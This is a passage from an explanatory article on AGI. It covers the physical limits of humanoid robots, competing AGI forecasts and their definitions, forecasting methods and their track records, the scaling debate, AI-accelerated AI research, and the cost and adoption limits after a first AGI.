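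**Wear and cost.** Sacra reports that Figure redesigned its robot's forearm and wrist electronics after the BMW pilot showed they were a weak point. A hand contains many small motors, gears or cables, and a household robot uses it for nearly everything. Durability matters as much as the purchase price. A $20,000 robot that lasts three years costs about $560 a month before repairs and electricity, while one that lasts ten years costs about $170.

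**Safety.** Engineers can make an ordinary industrial arm safe by putting a fence around it and cutting the power when somebody comes too close. A robot that balances on two legs falls over when its power is cut. If a 70-kilogram humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases:

$$70 \times 9.8 \times 0.8 \approx 550 \text{ joules}$$

A 7-kilogram bowling ball dropped from 8 metres would hit the ground with the same energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from full-size walking robots, but most kitchens are too small for that. The International Organization for Standardization has been drafting a safety standard for industrial robots that must actively balance, because the older rules assume a machine without power stays where it is.

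Software can reduce the risk. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that its planner stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work only when the area is clear. This may work well in a warehouse, but a home robot that stopped whenever someone was near could not help a frail person out of a chair. Designers can also avoid the problem by using a wide, wheeled base, as Robot.com does, but the robot then can't climb stairs.

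### Would AGI solve robotics by itself?

One argument is that robots being far behind doesn't matter much, because good robots would follow soon after AGI. A machine that could do any intellectual job could also do robotics engineering. Millions of copies could work at once, writing control programs, designing robot hands and planning experiments.

There is already some evidence that better general models help robots directly. The ninth-placed BEHAVIOR team gave 14 chores to an agent called Astra, apparently based on OpenAI's model of that name, which used tools to look around and move. It earned 64% of the partial credit on those chores, compared with 11% for π0.5. The comparison exaggerates Astra's advantage because the team chose chores on which π0.5 was weak, and chores are easier in a simulator than in a real kitchen. Still, the result suggests that robots partly lack planning and the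 ability to recover from mistakes, which language models can increasingly supply.

The argument is much weaker for work that has to happen in the physical world. If engineers want a robot hand to last five years at four hours a day, they have to test it for 7,300 hours, which takes ten months even if the test runs day and night. Heavier loads can shorten the test, but they may wear out different parts. AGI could choose better designs and test a hundred at once, but it would still have to wait for the parts to wear.

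Gathering evidence that robots are safe around people would also take time. If the acceptable rate were one serious injury per million hours, a company would need about three million hours without a serious injury, by the same reasoning as before. A thousand robots working four hours a day would take two years to log that many hours. Ten thousand would take ten weeks, but somebody would have to build them and let them into homes before that evidence existed.

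| Work | How much AGI could speed it up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and control software | A great deal | Some runs on real robots |
| Simulators | A great deal | Measuring friction, stiffness and wear |
| Designing hands and sensors | A lot | Making and testing prototypes |
| Testing durability | Somewhat, with many tests at once | Months of use for each design |
| Building factories and suppliers | Somewhat | Construction, tools and materials |
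| Showing that robots are safe near people | Somewhat, with larger fleets | Hours of real use, and regulators' decisions |

These steps limit the overall gain. If a new robot hand takes six months to design and six to build and test, making the design work 50 times faster cuts the total from 12 months to a little over six. The gain could be larger, because a better designer would need fewer rounds of testing, and a more accurate simulator could replace some of them.

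AGI might also find ways around the shortage of robots. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson suggest that AI systems could first direct human workers. An untrained person with a headset and an expert's instructions could assemble parts or run tests, so people could build the first factories for advanced robots without already having such robots.

Manufacturing would probably remain the slowest step. Elon Musk has said that nearly every part of Tesla's humanoid is new and has no supply chain, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*. Bank of America expects humanoid shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. Its yearly forecasts, as reported by Finance.ua, add up to about 2.8 million robots over those five years. If all of them went to US homes, only about one household in 46 would have one.

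## How far away is AGI, and why do forecasters disagree?

AGI forecasters mostly have the same evidence, but their predicted dates range from September 2026 to the 2050s and later. Some of this spread comes from different definitions of AGI, since a machine that can do most people's desk work will probably exist before one that could discover general relativity. The rest comes from disagreement about how fast AI is improving and whether present methods can provide the abilities it still lacks.

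### Claims that AGI is already here

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as the beginning of "the AGI era". According to Live Science, he said at the launch that people would probably date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Earlier in the year, he had said he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World. Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

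Huang also wrote in his post that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. The Next Web (2026) points out that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Texas. In March, Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, even one that doesn't last, but Fortune (2026) notes that his September post didn't mention this definition. Nobody has yet shown that Astra can create such a company.

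The AGI Society, which is linked to a long-running research conference on AGI, examined both men's claims in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It found that neither had given a definition, a test or a threshold. Researchers do not generally agree on a test for AGI, so the Society compared Astra's published results with many of the tests they have proposed.

The results are strong but uneven. OpenAI reports 72.6% on the desktop workflows of OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on a test of professional work called Agents' Last Exam, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers business workflows across several applications. For Turing's imitation game, the Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It also notes that a different, unreleased model produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, so the proof doesn't show what Astra can do.

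One of the tests is a list of ten tasks that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up in 2024 for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They would count success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, and writing 10,000 lines of working code from a layperson's description. Three others are writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays, and making Nobel-quality discoveries.

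This list is much harder to satisfy than the "well-educated adult" standard, although Fortune presents it as a concrete version of that standard. A system can fail only two tasks, so it must manage at least one of those last three, which hardly any well-educated adult could do. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts for this reason. The criticism of the list is fair, but it doesn't provide the evidence that Huang left out.

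Astra may also fall short of less demanding standards. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he fully expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Live Science reports that Astra scored the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Artificial Analysis's index of general performance, and did worse on scientific programming and long documents. Legg's test for minimal AGI requires months of searching for weaknesses like these, and nobody has published such a search for Astra.

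### The forecasts and their definitions

In late November 2026, Legg raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The 50% was for minimal AGI. Hassabis said in October that he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published its newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group predicts two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

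Other forecasts combine many people's estimates. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, and AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Jason Lee, 2026) gives the definition that the Institute's panel used.

| Forecaster | When | What has to exist | Forecast |
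|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | An agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | All human cognitive abilities, by his January definition | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system that passes a Turing test, does well on exam questions and plays an old video game | August 2028 |
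| Metaculus, "general AI" | July 2026 | A longer Turing test, broad knowledge, programming and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | Any economically valuable task at human level | About ten years |
| AI Impacts' survey | 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April–May 2026 | AI that beats top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Median of 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

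The two Metaculus dates are four years apart partly because only one of the questions requires the AI to assemble a model car, which takes a robot. Some forecasts don't define AGI at all. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* for 2026 ends its predictions with "AGI 2027", and Jason Lee asks how anyone will score that prediction a year later.

Hassabis has shortened his forecast the most quickly. In January 2026 he said AGI was five to ten years away and that existing systems were nowhere near it, but in the spring he said 2030, give or take a year. If his definition hasn't changed, he now expects a machine capable of Einstein's or Picasso's achievements within about three years. Tom's Guide reports that he has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments take AI more seriously. Marcus agrees with Hassabis's January view and expects no AGI this decade.

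Old forecasts also keep circulating. In October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported Kokotajlo's January figure as if it were current. But in April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones. In August he gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and in November he said 2027.

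### What a median of 2050 means

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a median date of 2050 if it comes by then. A median date means that half the probability falls before it, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly:

$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.40$$

The panel therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at somewhat below 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches $0.5/0.8 = 62.5\%$, which happens some years after 2050.

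This would be exact for one person, but the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians over a whole panel, and the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Here is an invented panel of three:

| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Chloe | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **16%** |

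Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median panellist puts the chance at only 16%. This gap may be much smaller for the real panel, but calculating the exact figure would require its individual answers.

### How forecasters get their dates

**Time horizons.** The simplest method chooses a time horizon that would count as success and extends the trend until it gets there. In April, Kokotajlo guessed that an Automated Coder would need to complete year-long tasks 80% of the time, having previously assumed three years. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours that month. If a working year has 2,000 hours, the number of doublings needed is:

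$$\log_2\left(\frac{2{,}000}{3.1}\right) \approx 9.3$$

The date then depends on which of METR's doubling times we use. This table assumes that 80% horizons grow as fast as the 50% horizons METR based them on:

| Doubling time | One-year tasks | Three-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | July 2028 | December 2028 |
| 129 days (since 2023) | August 2029 | February 2030 |
| 196 days (since 2019) | April 2031 | February 2032 |

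The choice of trend matters much more than the choice between one year and three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two "huge weaknesses" of the method: nobody knows which finite horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder, and forecasters disagree about whether the doubling time will keep shrinking. The tasks behind the trend are also mostly software tasks, so even a correct forecast for automated programming wouldn't tell us when AGI will arrive.

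Naam objects that real work doesn't follow the trend. In OpenAI's own data, the length of internal tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's original scenario predicted. The data cover only four months at one company, but they come from the kind of work these forecasts are supposed to be about.

The AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them 1.5 times as fast as they would be without it, the gain is 0.5, and it doubles to 1 when they become twice as fast. The forecaster measures how long each doubling takes and extends the trend until the gain reaches the level expected of an Automated Coder. This method relies on programmers judging their own speed correctly, which people often fail to do.

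An index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale, so it can use harder tests to track progress after models max out the easier ones. This makes it useful for detecting whether progress has sped up. But no score on the index marks AGI, and abilities that benchmarks don't measure, such as learning a job over six months, don't affect the score.

Surveys of AI researchers can reflect considerations that trend lines omit, but relying on them means assuming that people who build AI are good at predicting it. The answers also depend heavily on wording. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. Machines that could do every task could do every occupation, so the 69-year difference is hard to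 justify.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, compared forecasts with results. He found that the public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

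| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026; 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
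| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems (over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | Claimed in September 2026; a machine-checked proof of another in November |

Todd's forecasts for the first two questions were higher than most of the panel's. He had assumed that progress might return to its slower pre-2024 rate. He gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem by December 2027, because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions and having new ideas.

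Other forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. More recently, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) described reasonably compelling arguments that models might reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Todd found that company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen. Events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research.

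According to Jason Lee, the *State of AI Report* scored its ten predictions for the previous year as two right, five partly right and three wrong.

Recent results therefore give a good reason to move slow forecasts earlier, though it's less clear by how much. These results mostly concern benchmarks and revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A forecaster who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics by 28 years may have underestimated progress toward AGI by much less, because proofs are unusually easy to check.

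### More scale or new ideas?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 AI researchers in March 2025. Voss reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. He gives diminishing returns from hardware and a shortage of good training data as the reasons. The survey came before Astra, the Riemann proof and most of the current agents, so many respondents may have changed their minds.

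Marcus has argued against scaling the longest. He says that scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power, are observations that can stop holding, as Moore's Law did for chips. R&D World reports that in an October 2025 talk he cited Meta's disappointing Llama 4 and the underwhelming launch of GPT-5. The models of 2026 have weakened this evidence considerably. His other argument, that models do badly on problems that differ from their training, is harder to dismiss, although Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against the strong version.

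Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little experience, and that making models larger won't give them this ability. The argument is strong if AGI means efficient learning, as in Chollet's measure. But Bouchard puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. To be that confident, a forecaster has to be almost certain both that present methods can't be fixed and that nobody will find a new method that works by then.

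On the other side, Todd argued in March 2025 that pre-training, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better agent software would all keep producing progress through 2028, and so far they have. Alexandr Wang goes further, claiming that models no longer lack intelligence.

Researchers who agree on what current models lack can still disagree about how to fix it. *Что будет после AGI* (2026) summarises an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind about the routes from AGI to superintelligence. Genewein lists continual learning, world models, decision-making and forming fundamentally new concepts as weaknesses of current models, and says researchers disagree about whether existing designs can overcome them. Hassabis named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as gaps in April, and in October he still expected AGI within three years.

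Difficulty coming up with new concepts may be the weakness that is shrinking fastest. Inc. Russia reports that on 25 November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran presented an 83-page approach to quantum gravity he had developed with Astra. It isn't a complete theory, and physicists are still debating it. A computer can't confirm it in a day the way it can a proof in Lean.

The choice between scale and new ideas is also less sharp than the debate suggests. Reasoning models were a new idea in 2024, and they spread through the industry within months because companies already had large models to train this way. Trends since then include the effects of that idea and many smaller ones, so a forecaster who extends them is assuming that useful ideas will keep arriving at about the recent rate. That assumption is reasonable for abilities that have improved steadily, but much riskier for learning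 on the job, which has no long record of measured progress.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* calls the gap between how well AI does clean tasks and messy ones one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure it so far are odd experiments, such as simulated vending-machine businesses and a real café with an AI manager that has to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

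### Would AI research by AI shorten the wait?

If models can do AI research, they might find the missing ideas themselves. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts mainly because METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of this was less than 4%.

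Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubled pace would imply a much larger effect on researchers. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If growth in compute hasn't sped up, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. But finding better algorithms requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

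$$\text{pace of algorithms} = \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

If compute stays the same, it takes four to nine times as much labour to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast. Cotra raises the labour estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She notes that her estimate fits the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, but METR considered those reports very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

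The AI Futures Project used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing good ideas and experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the extra research speed gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
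| Extending Anthropic's data on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods use the same company's data and an error in those data could shift several dates together. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors.

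METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable choices in the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers gives 1.4. Zvi notes that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are counted, and outsiders can't test those. Infobae reports that the earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

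These differences matter a great deal for the wait. Suppose AGI would take eight more years at the old pace:

| Pace compared with the old one | Wait |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 7.3 years |
| 1.4 times | 5.7 years |
| 1.9 times | 4.2 years |
| 1.9 times now, doubling every year | 2.0 years |

The last row shows what happens if faster research produces better AI researchers, which speed up research again. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Experiments still need chips, and ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself (ETV Bharat,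 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Using AI to do AI research will probably bring AGI sooner, because it already saves researchers time and nothing in the evidence suggests this will reverse. It could bring AGI forward by months or by most of a decade, depending on whether the speedups compound, which one year of acceleration can't establish. Zvi takes a similar position in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless there is a slowdown.

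The eight years in this example also depend on the assumption that further progress on the index would lead to AGI. If AGI requires something else, such as the ability to learn from six months in a job, faster progress on well-specified tasks brings it closer only if that progress helps researchers find the missing method.

### From the first AGI to ordinary use

The first AGI could exist for years before most people could use it, because it might initially cost far more than hiring a person. Genewein estimates that an intellectual task that needs $1 billion of computing today could cost $1,000 in ten years, which means the cost would fall about fourfold every year. At that rate, a system that initially cost 100 times a worker's wage would match the wage after a little over three years.

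That fall in cost applies to a fixed level of ability, and the newest models can cost more than the ones they replace. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra, 2.5 times its prices for GPT-5.6 Sol. Live Science reports that Astra cost about 75% more per task on Artificial Analysis's general tests, even though it wrote fewer tokens.

Chips and electricity limit how many copies can run. Huang wrote that another 400,000 Nvidia processors would come online next. A rack of 72 processors draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so 400,000 need about 670 megawatts before cooling, which is two-thirds of a large nuclear reactor's output. Companies can improve software in weeks, but power stations and transmission lines take years to build. Genewein thinks the number of available agents could grow more than a thousandfold by 2030, even with physical and economic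 limits.

Firms also take time to reorganise. Todd reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, which was more than the 4% forecasters had expected but still a small share. American factories took about 40 years after the first public power stations opened to get half their mechanical power from electric motors, partly because the factories had to be redesigned around the motors. AGI could spread faster, since it could be delivered over existing networks and help firms adopt it. But hospitals, courts and banks would still have to decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

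AI companies might delay AGI deliberately. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, then paused training of its most capable models in September. Dario Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Huang and President Trump did not. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, Amodei has since published a second essay that sets out what legislation should include. Pauses of a few weeks hardly affect a forecast of AGI in 2028, but a binding agreement could delay AGI by years. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial slowdown in its forecasts.

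A company could use an AGI internally for months before telling anyone, so a slower release wouldn't necessarily mean that AGI arrived later. METR found that unreleased models were responsible for Anthropic's acceleration. A forecast of when AGI will exist and a forecast of when the public will know about it could therefore give different dates and both be right.
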